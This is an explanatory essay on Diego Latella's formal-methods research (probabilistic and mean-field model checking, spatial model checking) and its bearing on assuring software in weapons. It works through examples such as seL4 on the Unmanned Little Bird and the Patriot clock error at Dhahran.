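# Diego Latella's formal methods research and its bearing on the assurance of AI in weapons

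## Latella's career and what it means to assure a system

Diego Latella is an Italian computer scientist who spent his career at the National Research Council (CNR) in Pisa. His field is formal methods, the mathematical languages and techniques engineers use to specify systems and prove properties of them. He has also written and lectured for many years, mostly in Italian, on computers in weapons and in nuclear forces.

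Both activities raise the question of what would justify trusting the software in a weapon. An army can test the software before buying it and later review how it performed in use. Neither helps much with situations that nobody rehearsed, and nobody wants to use nuclear forces to get a performance record. A verification researcher can add mathematical proof, which may cover situations that no one has tried. The researcher can also say exactly what a proof leaves out, which may be the more useful contribution for a weapon.

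### Working life and public roles

Latella graduated in computer science from the University of Pisa in 1983, spent two years as an associate researcher in the department there, and joined Italy's National Research Council (CNR) in 1986. Scienza in rete's biographical note *Diego Latella* lists him in the Formal Methods and Tools laboratory of ISTI, the council's institute for information science and technology. He also lectured at the university from 1988 to 2008. He had retired by June 2025, when he signed a mailing-list post as a former senior researcher (Latella, 2025).

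He also helped start a working group on formal methods for industrial critical systems within ERCIM, a European consortium of informatics and mathematics institutes. "Critical" here means roughly that a failure could kill people or cost a great deal of money. Gnesi and Latella (1999) expressed the concern behind such a group in *Towards reliable computer systems*, arguing that society already depended heavily on computers, that computers would spread further into its most critical activities, and that their reliability and performance therefore had to improve. Performance matters alongside reliability because a correct warning that arrives too late is not much better than a wrong one. Latella's research covered both. He worked on process algebras, which are small formal languages for describing components that act at the same time and interact, and on versions of them that include probabilities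 and random delays.

Latella also belonged to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), an American group that criticised military computing. He was national secretary of the Unione degli Scienziati Per Il Disarmo (USPID), the Italian scientists' union for disarmament, from 2010 to 2019, according to *Proposta di costituzione di un Gruppo Interdisciplinare su Scienza, Tecnologia e Società* (Colombetti, Latella and Lenci, 2020). The physicist Francesco Forti had taken over by June 2020 and still held the post in June 2026, when he helped organise the conference announced in the Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei's *Proliferazione/non-proliferazione nucleare, oggi (ricordando Francesco Calogero)* (2026). However, an online profile of the union, *Unione degli Scienziati Per Il Disarmo*, still lists Latella as secretary. He sits on the board of ISODARCO, an international school on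 disarmament that the physicists Edoardo Amaldi and Carlo Schaerf founded in 1966. Since 1996 he has organised and taught courses on ethics and computing for Pisa's computer science students.

The note in Scienza in rete also records Latella's underlying conviction that researchers must aim for the just and ethical application of their results as well as for scientific excellence, and that their privileged position makes them responsible for their work's effects on society. He applied this view to his own profession in another mailing-list post, where he recommended an article by the nuclear-security scholar Andrew Futter and wrote that computer scientists should take a more active part in discussing AI, cyber operations and nuclear weapons.

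USPID belongs to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, so Latella led an organisation with a declared position on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. That is a reason to check his claims about software rather than accept them on his authority, but not a reason to think them false. Most of them can be checked.

### The technical critique of military computing

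CPSR, the group Latella joined, grew out of a mailing list that computer scientists at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto set up in 1981 because they feared nuclear war. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) traces the group's first decade through archives and interviews. In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for automatic defences against Soviet missiles. That same year the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative to develop AI, beginning with three military applications: an autonomous vehicle, an assistant for pilots, and a system for managing a carrier battle group.

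CPSR's members debated whether to object that such systems were wrong or that they would not work. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, favoured the technical argument, and it became the group's trademark. CPSR argued that nobody could test the missile shield properly, since the only full test would be the war itself. It also argued that an enemy might attack in a way the designers had not foreseen, and that the software would have to be so large and complex that nobody could make it trustworthy. David Parnas, a computer scientist on the project's advisory panel, did not share all of CPSR's objections to computers in nuclear weapons research, but he resigned from the panel in 1985 because he considered the project's stated goals unattainable.

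Severo Ornstein, Smith and Lucy Suchman wrote in 1984 that artificial intelligence systems, like all computer systems, "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations". They called this a fundamental limit on reliability and concluded that nobody should use such systems to make decisions that could have devastating consequences.

A technical objection can persuade an engineer who has nothing against the weapon, which a moral objection usually can't. But it depends on the state of engineering, and it lapses if somebody finds a way to show that the software works. CPSR's argument against the missile shield lost force because the Cold War ended, not because anyone had shown that. The group turned after 1989 towards privacy and civil liberties online, as Finn and DuPont recount, and closed in 2011, while Latella stayed with the original subject.

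### His main public texts

- In 2006 he published "Il caso dei Patriot nella guerra del Golfo" in the magazine *Sapere*, on the Patriot anti-missile system in the 1991 Gulf War.
- *Artificial Intelligence, Vulnerabilities, and Autonomous Weapons* (2019) is a lecture that he gave in January of that year at ISODARCO's winter course in Andalo, in the Italian Alps.
- In 2021 he published "Sicurezza informatica, armi nucleari e stabilità strategica", on computer security, nuclear weapons and strategic stability, in *IRIAD Review*, the journal of the research institute Archivio Disarmo.
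- *Caratteristiche, prospettive e problematicità dell'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2023), a book chapter that he wrote with Gian Piero Siroli and Guglielmo Tamburrini, introduces machine learning and its limits to readers concerned with autonomous weapons.
- In 2025 he contributed a chapter on the security of military computer systems to a report that the Italian foreign ministry helped to fund, Battistelli, Tamburrini and colleagues' *Lo stato dell'Intelligenza Artificiale in ambito militare e le prospettive di regolazione* (2025).

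In June 2026, Latella and Tamburrini gave a joint talk in Rome on AI and cyber vulnerabilities in command and control. According to the abstract published by the Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei, Latella's half covered the security of American military systems, as described in official public documents, and the connection between cyber attacks and nuclear risk.

Latella's 2025 chapter refers readers to two 1987 works from the older tradition, Alan Borning's article "Computer system reliability and nuclear war" and *Computers in Battle: Will They Work?*, a collection that Gary Chapman, CPSR's executive director, co-edited. USPID gave a 2018 workshop in Pisa nearly the same title as the collection, "Computer in battaglia". The union had already issued an analysis of the Patriot missile system in 1992.

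### Specification, testing, verification, dependability, assurance

People use these words loosely, but much of the argument about weapons depends on distinguishing them. A lift in a ten-storey building illustrates the differences.

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. For the lift, it might require that the doors never open unless the car is standing at a floor, and that the car eventually answers every call. A specification is only as good as its writer's foresight. If someone presses the button on a floor that is on fire, a controller that answers every call will carry its passengers to the fire. Lifts have a special mode for fires because someone foresaw this case and included it in the specification.

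Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and comparing its behaviour with the specification. Suppose the lift has one call button on each of ten landings and ten more in the car. Each button is either lit or unlit, so there are 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. Multiplying by ten positions of the car, three states of motion (up, down, still) and two states of the doors gives about 63 million situations, including those that should never occur. A tester who checked one per second would need two years to check them all once. Some faults also appear only when situations occur in a particular order.

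So testers try a sample of rides and use statistics to work out how much they can conclude from it. If the chance of a failure on any one ride is *p*, the chance that *n* independent rides all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once *p* is larger than about 3/*n*. After a thousand faultless rides, a tester can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than three rides in a thousand will fail. Getting down to one in a million takes about three million faultless rides. The test rides must also resemble the real ones, as they do for a lift, because next year's passengers will behave much like this year's. In these terms, CPSR's complaint about the missile shield was that nobody could sample the conditions of a war that had not happened.

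In Latella's field, verification means showing by mathematical reasoning that every possible behaviour of a program, or of a model of it, satisfies the specification. (Military engineers often use the word more broadly, to include testing.) One technique is model checking, which automatically checks whether a mathematical model of a system satisfies a stated property. A computer can easily work through 63 million situations and the possible orders among them, so it doesn't have to rely on a sample, as testing does. But the model may differ from the real lift. If the engineers assumed that the floor sensor always works, their proof applies only to lifts with working sensors. If the sensor sticks, the controller may open the doors onto an empty shaft, even though the proof is correct.

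Dependability is a property of the system as a whole. Latella's 2025 chapter takes its definition from a 2004 paper by Algirdas Avižienis, Jean-Claude Laprie, Brian Randell and Carl Landwehr, which defines it as the ability to deliver a function or service that can justifiably be trusted. The word "justifiably" matters because passengers trust lifts without thinking about it, and their trust is not evidence that the machinery is safe. The 2004 paper also distinguishes faults, errors and failures, which people often confuse in ordinary speech. A fault is the underlying defect, such as a wrong line of code. An error is the incorrect internal state that the fault produces, such as a controller that has registered the wrong floor. A failure is what the user encounters, such as a door that opens onto an empty shaft. Designers can try to prevent faults, find and remove them, estimate how many remain,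 or build the system to tolerate them. Formal methods serve mainly for prevention and removal. A mechanical catch that holds the landing door shut unless the car is behind it is an example of tolerance, and it protects passengers even from a defect that no one knows about.

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave as required. Unlike dependability, it requires somebody to have that confidence. A lift may be dependable even though nobody can show that it is, and a careful buyer should then refuse it. The evidence for the lift would combine a proof about the controller, tests of the sensor, the design of the catch and a record of inspections, each covering something the others don't.

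A weapon needs the same ingredients, plus evidence that it can withstand an enemy who is trying to make it fail. Lift passengers don't try to deceive the floor sensor, but an adversary will study a weapon's sensors to deceive them and will look for the one input in a million on which the system goes wrong. A low failure rate under ordinary conditions is therefore weaker evidence for a weapon than for a lift, so military testers also employ red teams, groups of hackers whose job is to break in.

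### Where the two lines of work meet

The clearest documented link between Latella's research and his public writing is a short passage in his chapter for Battistelli and colleagues. He writes there that designers can apply methods that minimise malfunctions and vulnerabilities in their systems, and that they can address security and dependability "by design", from the earliest stages, instead of repairing defects after someone reports them. For the first claim he cites Christel Baier and Joost-Pieter Katoen's 2008 textbook *Principles of Model Checking*, Natarajan Shankar's 2009 survey of automated deduction (the use of programs to construct proofs), and his own introduction to the field, Latella (2013), in *Formal Methods*. That introduction opens a survey of industrial applications, so it belongs to the same effort as the ERCIM group.

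He does not cite his papers on stochastic models, in which events have probabilities and random delays, or on mean-field approximation, a way of analysing a very large population of similar components by following only the fraction in each state. The 2023 chapter had an obvious place to cite this research. In it Latella and colleagues describe swarms of simple robots that coordinate to do what none could do alone, and Latella had spent years on the mathematics of collective systems. For that passage they cite a specialist journal and a study of swarm robotics by other researchers.

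Latella's public case therefore rests on knowledge common to formal methods researchers, not on his own theorems. This makes it easier to assess, because readers need not follow any stochastic process algebra. It also means that his deep technical record supports the case less than they might suppose. The record does show that he knows from practice what a proof requires and how much it leaves to assumption.

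The passage also shows where Latella differs from the critics of the 1980s. Parnas held that the goals of the missile shield could not be met. Latella's complaint about ordinary software is that the methods exist but developers seldom use them throughout a project, because they think them too expensive. The two exceptions he names are CHERI, a combined hardware and software design that limits what each part of a program may access, and the Unmanned Little Bird, an autonomous helicopter that engineers protected against cyber attack with formally verified software. Both were already in the bibliography of his 2019 lecture. He also limits his claim for formal methods by using the verb "minimise", which leaves room for undetected faults.

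## What can be proved about a mathematical model

An electrical engineer can derive an equation from a drawing of an oscillator circuit and solve it to find the circuit's resonant frequency before anyone builds it. Latella (2016) used this example in *On Formal Methods for Collective Adaptive System Engineering* to argue that designers of critical software should work the same way. He wrote that society wouldn't let even an average civil engineer claim to manage without mathematics, but that most computer scientists still undervalue it in their own engineering.

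Latella's research provides equivalents of the drawing, the equation and the solution for one class of system, those made up of many similar components that influence one another, such as computers on a network, shared bicycles or robots. Each step involves assumptions, and the final proof depends on all of them.

### Describing the components

The counterpart of the drawing is a process algebra. Latella, Loreti and Massink (2013), in *On-the-fly Fast Mean-Field Model-Checking*, use a very small one. Their running example is a computer worm, and the description of one computer takes four lines, of which the first is:

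```
S := inf_ext.E + inf_sus.E
```

The capital letters are the states a computer can be in: susceptible (S), infected with a dormant worm (E), infected with an active worm (I) and recovered (R). The dot means "and then", and the plus sign means "or". A susceptible computer can catch the worm from outside the network (inf_ext) or from another computer (inf_sus), and either way moves to state E. In the other three lines, each state has one action: the dormant worm activates, a patch removes the active worm, and a recovered computer eventually becomes susceptible again because new versions of the worm appear.

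One rule turns this description into a graph. Wherever a line contains an action followed by a state, an arrow labelled with that action goes from the state being defined to the state that follows. Here that gives four states and five arrows, and every possible history of a computer is a path along the arrows. A program can apply the rule mechanically, so two engineers with the same description always get the same graph, whereas they might get different graphs from a description in English.

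In this process algebra, the computers affect each other only indirectly, through the proportion of the network in each state. Many others also let components synchronise, so that one can send a message only when another is ready to receive it.

### Adding probabilities and asking questions

The graph shows what can happen but not how likely it is. Latella and his co-authors therefore attach a probability to each action. In each time step, for example, a susceptible computer catches the worm from outside with probability 0.1, and a dormant worm activates with probability 0.4. The probability of catching it from another computer is 0.2 times the fraction of computers whose worm is active. A computer stays as it is with whatever probability is left over.

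This makes the graph a Markov chain, a model that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the present state. Other process algebras use random delays instead of time steps. An action with rate *r* happens after an average wait of 1/*r*. The wait follows an exponential distribution because that is the only continuous distribution for which the time already spent waiting does not affect the time remaining.

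Engineers can write questions about a Markov chain in PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic). A typical PCTL formula states that the probability of failure within *t* steps is below *p*. For the worm, the formula P≤p(true U≤k i) means that the probability that this computer has an active worm within *k* steps is at most *p*. The U stands for "until", and an engineer can replace "true" with a condition that must hold in the meantime. Formulas can also contain other formulas. For example, Latella and colleagues check the probability of reaching, within *k* steps, a state in which the computer is still clean but has a probability above 0.3 of having an active worm within the next five steps.

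A model checker can find the answer by working through the steps. Let *x*ₖ(*s*) be the probability of reaching the goal within *k* steps from state *s*. It is 1 if *s* is already a goal state. It is 0 if *s* breaks the condition, or if *k* is 0 and the goal hasn't been reached. Otherwise

*x*ₖ(*s*) = Σ P(*s*, *s*′) · *x*ₖ₋₁(*s*′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states *s*′ and P(*s*, *s*′) is the probability of moving there. The program compares the result with *p*. Even a one-in-a-billion path counts at its proper weight.

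### State explosion

Because *s* has to be a state of the whole system, the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of components. If each of *N* components has *S* states, the system has *S*ᴺ. A hundred computers that are each healthy or infected have 2¹⁰⁰ joint states, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A machine that examined a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

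Checking "on the fly" saves part of this work. Many model checkers build the whole graph first and then find every state that satisfies the formula. An on-the-fly checker starts from the state being checked, generates others only when the calculation reaches them, and stops following a path once its outcome is settled. Latella and colleagues compared theirs with PRISM, an established probabilistic model checker, on the worm model with eight computers, which has 4⁸ = 65,536 joint states. On three formulas PRISM took 108, 52 and 217 seconds, and the on-the-fly checker took 30, 3 and 86. However, the two methods are comparable in the worst case, and each extra computer still multiplies the number of states by four.

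Because the computers are interchangeable, the model can also be reduced by counting only how many are in each state. A hundred two-state computers then have 101 possibilities instead of 2¹⁰⁰. This loses nothing relevant, but it stops being practical when components have more states. A thousand components with four states each have about 168 million possible combinations of counts, and with ten states each they have about 3 × 10²¹.

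### Replacing the crowd by its average

The mean-field method goes further and stops treating the counts as random. FlyFast, the tool that Latella, Michele Loreti and Mieke Massink built, follows one chosen component exactly, with all its random moves. It replaces the rest of the population by a list of fractions, one for each state, which changes deterministically. If **μ**(*t*) is that list at time *t*, and **K**(**m**) is the table of one component's transition probabilities when the fractions are **m**, then

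**μ**(*t* + 1) = **μ**(*t*) · **K**(**μ**(*t*)).

The chosen component moves at random according to the same table. At each step it has at most *S* possible next states, whereas the full system could have *S*ᴺ. The calculation no longer depends on the population size, and FlyFast computed the answers to the worm questions for a large network in under a second.

A simpler infection with only two states is easy to work by hand. Suppose each of *N* computers is healthy or infected, and *m* is the infected fraction. In each step a healthy computer catches the infection with probability 0.4*m*, and an infected one recovers with probability 0.2. The mean-field equation is

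*m*′ = 0.8*m* + 0.4*m*(1 − *m*),

since four fifths of the infected computers stay infected and some of the healthy ones join them. Starting from *m* = 0.1, the fraction is 0.116 after one step, about 0.32 after ten and about 0.47 after twenty. It settles at 0.5, where new infections and repairs balance.

A healthy computer escapes infection in the first step with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.96, and in the second with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.116 = 0.9536. Its chance of infection within two steps is therefore 1 − 0.96 × 0.9536, or about 0.085. If the specification allows a chance of at most 0.1, the model satisfies it.

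This approximation is close even for a tiny network. With ten computers, one of them infected, the exact value is 0.083. But the approximation leaves out the chance that the infection dies out in the first step. This happens if the infected computer recovers and the other nine stay healthy, which has probability 0.2 × 0.96⁹, or about 0.14. In the mean-field model it never happens, because the infected fraction always rises from 0.1 to 0.116. With a thousand computers, a hundred of them infected, the probability is around 10⁻⁸⁶, which is small enough to ignore.

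### What the correctness theorem needs

Latella and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a PCTL formula is true of the full model exactly when it is true of the mean-field model. They built on a convergence theorem that Jean-Yves Le Boudec, David McDonald and Jochen Mundinger published in 2007.

- The transition probabilities must vary continuously with the fractions. A rule that disconnects every computer once more than half are infected would break this condition, because near one half a single extra infection changes everything.
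- The starting fractions must approach fixed values as *N* grows.
- The result holds for any fixed time, not for the indefinite future. In the example, any finite network eventually becomes free of infection, since every state leaves some chance of a complete recovery and no infection can start again after one. The mean-field fraction stays at 0.5 for ever.
- The formula must be "safe", meaning that no probability in it exactly equals the threshold it is compared with. The two-step infection probability is 0.084544 in the mean-field model and slightly lower for every finite *N*. So the claim that it is below 0.084544 is true of every actual network and false in the mean-field model.
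- *N* must be large enough, and the theorem gives no figure for how large that is.

The last condition is the awkward one in practice, because an engineer with 200 drones can't learn from the theorem whether 200 is enough. The engineer has to simulate the full model or check smaller cases exactly, and FlyFast supports both. In *Design and Optimisation of the FlyFast Front-end for Attribute-based Coordination*, Latella and Massink (2017) say that mean-field methods are approximations and should complement techniques such as simulation, which may be more accurate but often can't handle such large systems.

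The approximation is also less useful for safety because it predicts averages well but not the probability of rare events, such as most of a group failing together. People who worry about weapons usually worry about these rare events, and an analyst needs another method to calculate their probability.

### Robot swarms

Latella's technical work came closest to the subject of his public writing in *Analysing Robot Swarm Decision-making with Bio-PEPA* (Massink, Brambilla and colleagues, 2012), which models a swarm that must make a collective decision. His four co-authors included Marco Dorigo and Mauro Birattari, who specialise in swarm robotics. Bio-PEPA is a process algebra that other researchers had designed for biochemistry. It suits swarms because robots that meet and change their behaviour resemble molecules that collide and react, at least when the aim is to count them.

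The model has 32 robots and two paths, a short one divided into 8 sections and a long one divided into 15. Dividing the paths into sections is a way to represent travel time in a language that has no direct notion of distance. From this one description the researchers ran three kinds of analysis:

- stochastic simulation, which generates random histories of the swarm;
- fluid-flow analysis, which replaces the numbers of robots by smoothly changing quantities and is the continuous-time relative of the mean-field method;
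- statistical model checking, which generates many random histories and estimates from them how likely a formula is to hold.

Researchers normally build a separate model for each kind of analysis. If the results disagree, they can't easily tell whether the swarm is behaving in an interesting way or the models differ. Using one description for every analysis removes that doubt, and Massink and colleagues claim this consistency as the method's main advantage. Massink and Latella's later paper, *On the use of Bio-PEPA...* (2013), presents the method as a way to study both the swarm as a whole and the encounters between individual robots.

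Even with 32 robots, the model had too many states for traditional stochastic model checking, which is exhaustive, so the researchers used the statistical version in PRISM. Their evidence about the swarm is therefore closer to the test rides in the lift than to a proof. They could simulate far more runs than any tester could carry out, but only within the model. The fluid-flow analysis follows one smooth course from each starting point, so it can't give the probability that a small swarm will settle on the wrong path by chance.

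Later work on a related problem gives some idea of how well such models match robots. *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (2025) compares simulations of a robot swarm choosing between two options with equations describing that choice. The basic mean-field equations captured the swarm's behaviour only qualitatively, but equations adapted to the specific robots agreed closely with the simulations. Such equations can therefore work well, but they require detailed knowledge of the robots, and the simulations used to check them are themselves models.

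Massink and colleagues present their work as swarm robotics, so the connection with swarming weapons is an inference. It is mathematically reasonable, since armed drones that share out targets are also a population of similar components making a collective choice. However, the models contain no enemy, and someone who shoots down particular drones or feeds them false messages will not do so at a constant random rate.

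### Space, images and exact reduction

The models described so far leave out where the members of a population are. Latella gives the example of a bicycle-sharing scheme with twice as many parking slots as bicycles. On average, a station is very unlikely to be completely full or empty. This average is correct but misleading, because some stations are much more popular than others, and a user at one of those may often find no bicycle.

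Considerations like this led the Pisa group to spatial model checking, which checks statements about points in space, such as "from here one can reach an exit without crossing a wall". *Ten years of spatial model checking* (Ciancia, Latella and Massink, 2025) traces the change to large collective systems, where location matters as much as behaviour. The group now applies the technique mainly to medical scans, as described in *Model checking in space with applications to medical image analysis* (Ciancia, Latella and Massink, 2026).

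Latella's most recent technical paper, *Spatial Model Checking of Images via Minimised Models and Branching Bisimilarity* (Ciancia, Groote and colleagues, 2026), returns to the problem of size. It shrinks a model by merging points that satisfy the same formulas of its logic. The method translates the image into a graph of states and transitions and then applies branching bisimilarity, an equivalence from process algebra. Two states are equivalent if every transition from one can be matched by the other, ignoring steps that change nothing visible. An image of a maze 8,192 pixels square shrinks to seven states, including one for all the walls and another for all stretches of floor that connect a starting point to the exit.

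Unlike the mean-field method, this reduction is exact, so the small model satisfies the same formulas as the large one, however large that is. Checking the largest maze took 0.22 seconds on the reduced model and 3.85 on the full one, but encoding, minimising and converting it took about twelve minutes, mostly because the prototype was reading and writing files. The researchers expect the effort to be worthwhile when users check many formulas on one image and the tools no longer exchange huge files. How much a model shrinks depends on how much repetition it contains. A detailed television test card needed 945 states where the maze needed seven, and a system whose parts all differ in ways that matter would hardly shrink.

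### What a proof leaves open

The theorems above each relate one mathematical object to another. Latella and colleagues relate a large Markov chain to a small one, and Ciancia and colleagues relate an image to a graph. No theorem of this kind can relate the Markov chain to the network or the drones, because those aren't mathematical objects. Engineers have to establish that relationship by observation, and they can get it wrong in several ways.

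People who prove that a model meets its specification may have written the wrong specification. In the infection example, someone could prove that a given computer has less than a 0.1 chance of infection within two steps, when the owner might have needed to know the chance of losing half the network. In the spatial work, Ciancia and colleagues wrote a formula that picks out the ghosts in a scene from the video game *Pac-Man* by the arrangement of colours in their eyes. The formula works because nothing else in that scene has the same arrangement. In a picture where something else did, the checker would pick that out too. With brain scans, the group tests whether a formula describes a tumour by comparing its output with outlines drawn by human experts, and a proof can't replace that test. The group has also combined its formulas with a neural network for outlining tumours, which may improve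 precision but adds a component that nobody specified as explicitly.

The model may also leave out something the machine does. The computers in a FlyFast model all take their steps at the tick of a common clock, which real computers don't. Engineers who use verified software in railways and aircraft face the same problem with sensors, processors and operators.

A modest error in one parameter can also change a model's conclusion. The infected fraction in the example settles at 1 − 0.2/*b*, where *b* is the infection coefficient, set at 0.4. If the true value is 0.25, the fraction settles at 0.2 instead of 0.5, and if it is below 0.2, the infection fades away. The model checker will give a precise answer whether or not the value is right. Engineers can estimate such parameters from records for bicycles or office computers, but in a war the enemy influences them and has good reason to make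 the old estimates wrong.

Finally, the components may not be alike, or may not fail independently. Modellers can handle known differences. Latella and Massink give each component attributes such as its location, and FlyFast can accommodate several types of component, though this adds states. Hidden dependence is harder to handle. In FlyFast's models, each component makes its next move independently of the others, given the current fraction of components in each state. Suppose each of a hundred drones has a 1% chance of failing on a mission. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all of them is 10⁻²⁰⁰. If they all run the same software, and an input that crashes it has a 1% chance of occurring, the chance of losing all of them is 1%. The average loss is one drone in both cases.

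## How software has performed in real systems

Around 2000, Latella helped to check a control system for medium-sized and large railway networks. In *An automatic SPIN validation of a safety critical railway control system*, Gnesi and Latella (2000) describe two models of the system, each covering different aspects of its design. They used SPIN, a model checker that tests whether a property holds in every possible history but doesn't calculate probabilities.

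The researchers built faults into the models and checked whether the system stayed safe. Some components could go silent. Others had Byzantine faults, meaning they could misbehave in any way, for instance by sending contradictory messages to different partners. Railways don't normally face attackers, but a Byzantine component is a fair stand-in for one that an attacker has taken over. The check covers only the components that the model allows to fail, though, and the researchers had to simplify the models by hand to make them small enough for SPIN to check.

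In a similar study, *Verification of a Safety-Critical Railway Interlocking System with Real-Time Constraints*, Cimatti and Giunchiglia (2000) modelled a system for controlling railway stations and found faults that could have had serious consequences in the real system. They add that catching such errors before deployment makes debugging much cheaper. The study is evidence that modelling can find faults in a design, but not that it lowers the accident rate.

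### The Unmanned Little Bird

In 2013 DARPA hired professional hackers to attack Boeing's autonomous helicopter, the Unmanned Little Bird. They gained enough access to its systems to crash it or send it wherever they liked. In February 2017 it flew a routine mission in Arizona while under attack from rogue camera software and from a virus on a USB stick plugged in during maintenance. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the safety pilot on board never had to touch the controls. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, explain what had changed.

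The new foundation was seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what memory each program can use and what messages it can exchange. It has about 10,000 lines of C. Its developers proved, with a computer checking every step, that the code behaves only as its specification allows. They also proved that no program running on it can alter data or gain permissions unless the access policy allows it. For one family of processors, the proof extends to the machine code, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

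Boeing engineers who weren't formal methods specialists did most of the conversion. They first moved the old mission software, unchanged, into a virtual machine on top of seL4. This step added no security by itself. They then split the software into compartments with narrow channels between them and rewrote the parts for communication, cryptography and mission management. The camera software stayed on ordinary Linux in its own compartment. For the 2017 test, the attackers received all the code and documentation and full administrator rights inside the camera compartment, but they couldn't get out of it.

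A good deal remained unverified:

- Most of the software on the aircraft had no correctness proof. The rewritten parts used a programming language that rules out certain kinds of crash, but their authors could still have programmed the wrong behaviour.
- No theorem covered the whole aircraft. An informal argument connected the proofs about seL4 to the security of the mission computer.
- *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019), a set of slides on seL4, lists further gaps. The developers hadn't verified how the kernel starts up, had modelled the processor's caches only abstractly, and couldn't rule out leaks through the timing of operations.
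- For a quadcopter with the same architecture, the researchers assumed that the cryptography was sound and left radio jamming out of scope. An enemy might well start with jamming.

The proof covers every possible attempt to break out of a compartment, including those the attackers never thought of, provided its assumptions hold. The test was a way to find out whether any of those assumptions were false. But the property is narrow. It is roughly that only authorised commands reach the computer that flies the helicopter, and an authorised command can still be a mistake.

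### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery defending the air base never fired at it. Congress's auditors investigated, and GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to the way the battery's computer calculated time. (GAO was then the General Accounting Office and is now the Government Accountability Office.)

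The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, as one third does in decimal. The computer kept 23 of them after the point and dropped the rest:

0.1 × 2²³ = 838,860.8, which it cut to 838,860

error per tick = 0.8 / 2²³ ≈ 0.000000095 seconds

A hundred hours contain 3,600,000 ticks, so the accumulated error is 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954, or about 0.343 seconds. GAO gives 0.3433.

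After detecting a possible Scud, the radar looks for it next in a predicted patch of sky called the range gate. According to GAO, the error shifted the gate by 137 metres after 20 hours, enough for the system to lose its target, and by 687 metres after 100 hours. The 687-metre shift implies a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second. GAO elsewhere gives the speed as 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the shift about 575 metres, still more than enough to lose the target.

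However, a clock error of one part in a million shouldn't make the Patriot lose track of a missile. To predict a Scud's position, the computer needs only the time between two radar pulses. If the pulses come a second apart and both times have the same proportional error, the interval is wrong by a millionth of a second, in which a Scud moves less than two millimetres. Skeel (1992) pointed this out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* and explained why the error mattered anyway. When programmers adapted the Patriot to fast missiles, they added a more accurate routine for converting the time, but they didn't insert it in all of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it. The computer therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the full clock error of a third of a second remained in the result. Skeel doesn't name his source, but GAO's account alone doesn't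 explain why the errors failed to cancel.

The fault was a missing subroutine call, the error was an interval a third of a second too long, and the failure was a battery that didn't fire. Someone had introduced the fault while improving the program. In his chapter for Battistelli and colleagues, Latella similarly warns that manufacturers' updates can bring new vulnerabilities.

On 11 February, two weeks before the Scud attack on Dhahran, the Army received Israeli data showing that the Patriot's range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Officials assumed that other crews didn't run their Patriots for that long. They released corrected software on 16 February and told users on 21 February that "very long run times" could cause trouble, without saying how long that was. The battery at Dhahran had been on for over 100 hours when the Scud arrived. Switching it off and on again, which took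 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. GAO found that the new software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. According to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot missiles tragic failure might have been averted* (1991), the tape carrying it was in Saudi Arabia on 24 February. Both can be true if the tape took two days to reach the battery from where it arrived.

Formal verification could easily have exposed the inconsistent conversion if someone had specified how accurate the interval must be and for how long. But the designers had expected a Patriot to run for only a few hours in one place. After four hours the gate would have shifted by about 27 metres, or a tenth of its width, and the system would still have tracked its target. A proof that assumed short runs would have been correct, and the battery would still have failed at Dhahran. However, the proof would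 have given the officials a written limit on running time that they could have put in their message.

Even the Patriot's overall record in the Gulf War is disputed. The Army first claimed that it had intercepted 80% of the Scuds over Saudi Arabia and later reduced this to 70%, while testimony to Congress suggested that the true rate might be below 10%, or even zero. The Patriots had no built-in data recorders, and American commanders chose not to attach external ones because they feared that these might shut the system down. *Technical debate over Patriot performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviewed the Army's two studies and an analysis of television footage by two MIT scientists. It found that the Army's scores and the video scores contradicted each other, and that most of the technical objections to the video analysis were weak.

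### What American testers and auditors have found

Latella's 2025 chapter relies mostly on official American reports about computer security. The earliest is *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon. Latella writes that the Pentagon's red teams, using unsophisticated tools, made every exercise fail. The Board itself, as quoted in CTOvision's *Consider this Defense Science Board warning in light of the OPM hack*, makes the slightly weaker claim that the red teams disrupted or completely beat American forces with relative ease, using exploits available on the internet. Defense One's *DOD highly vulnerable to cyberattack from sophisticated opponents* (2013) adds that the teams were small and had little time.

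These exercises show that it was possible to disrupt American forces with few resources. They don't show how likely an enemy would be to succeed in a war. The Board finished collecting its information in August 2012, but later reports suggest that the problem persisted. In 2018, as Latella recounts, GAO reported that nearly all the weapons under development that Pentagon testers examined had vulnerabilities that could make a mission fail. SecurityInfo.it (2018), an Italian trade site, described a heavily censored Pentagon report on the national missile defence system, whose operators had neglected encryption and left some security patches uninstalled since 2013.

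Some software problems begin during development, long before any attack. In the early 1990s GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* described vague and changing requirements as a recurring problem. It also criticised developers who tested against inaccurate models or never tested the complete system. Formal specification directly addresses the vague requirements, because a model checker can't check an ambiguous requirement.

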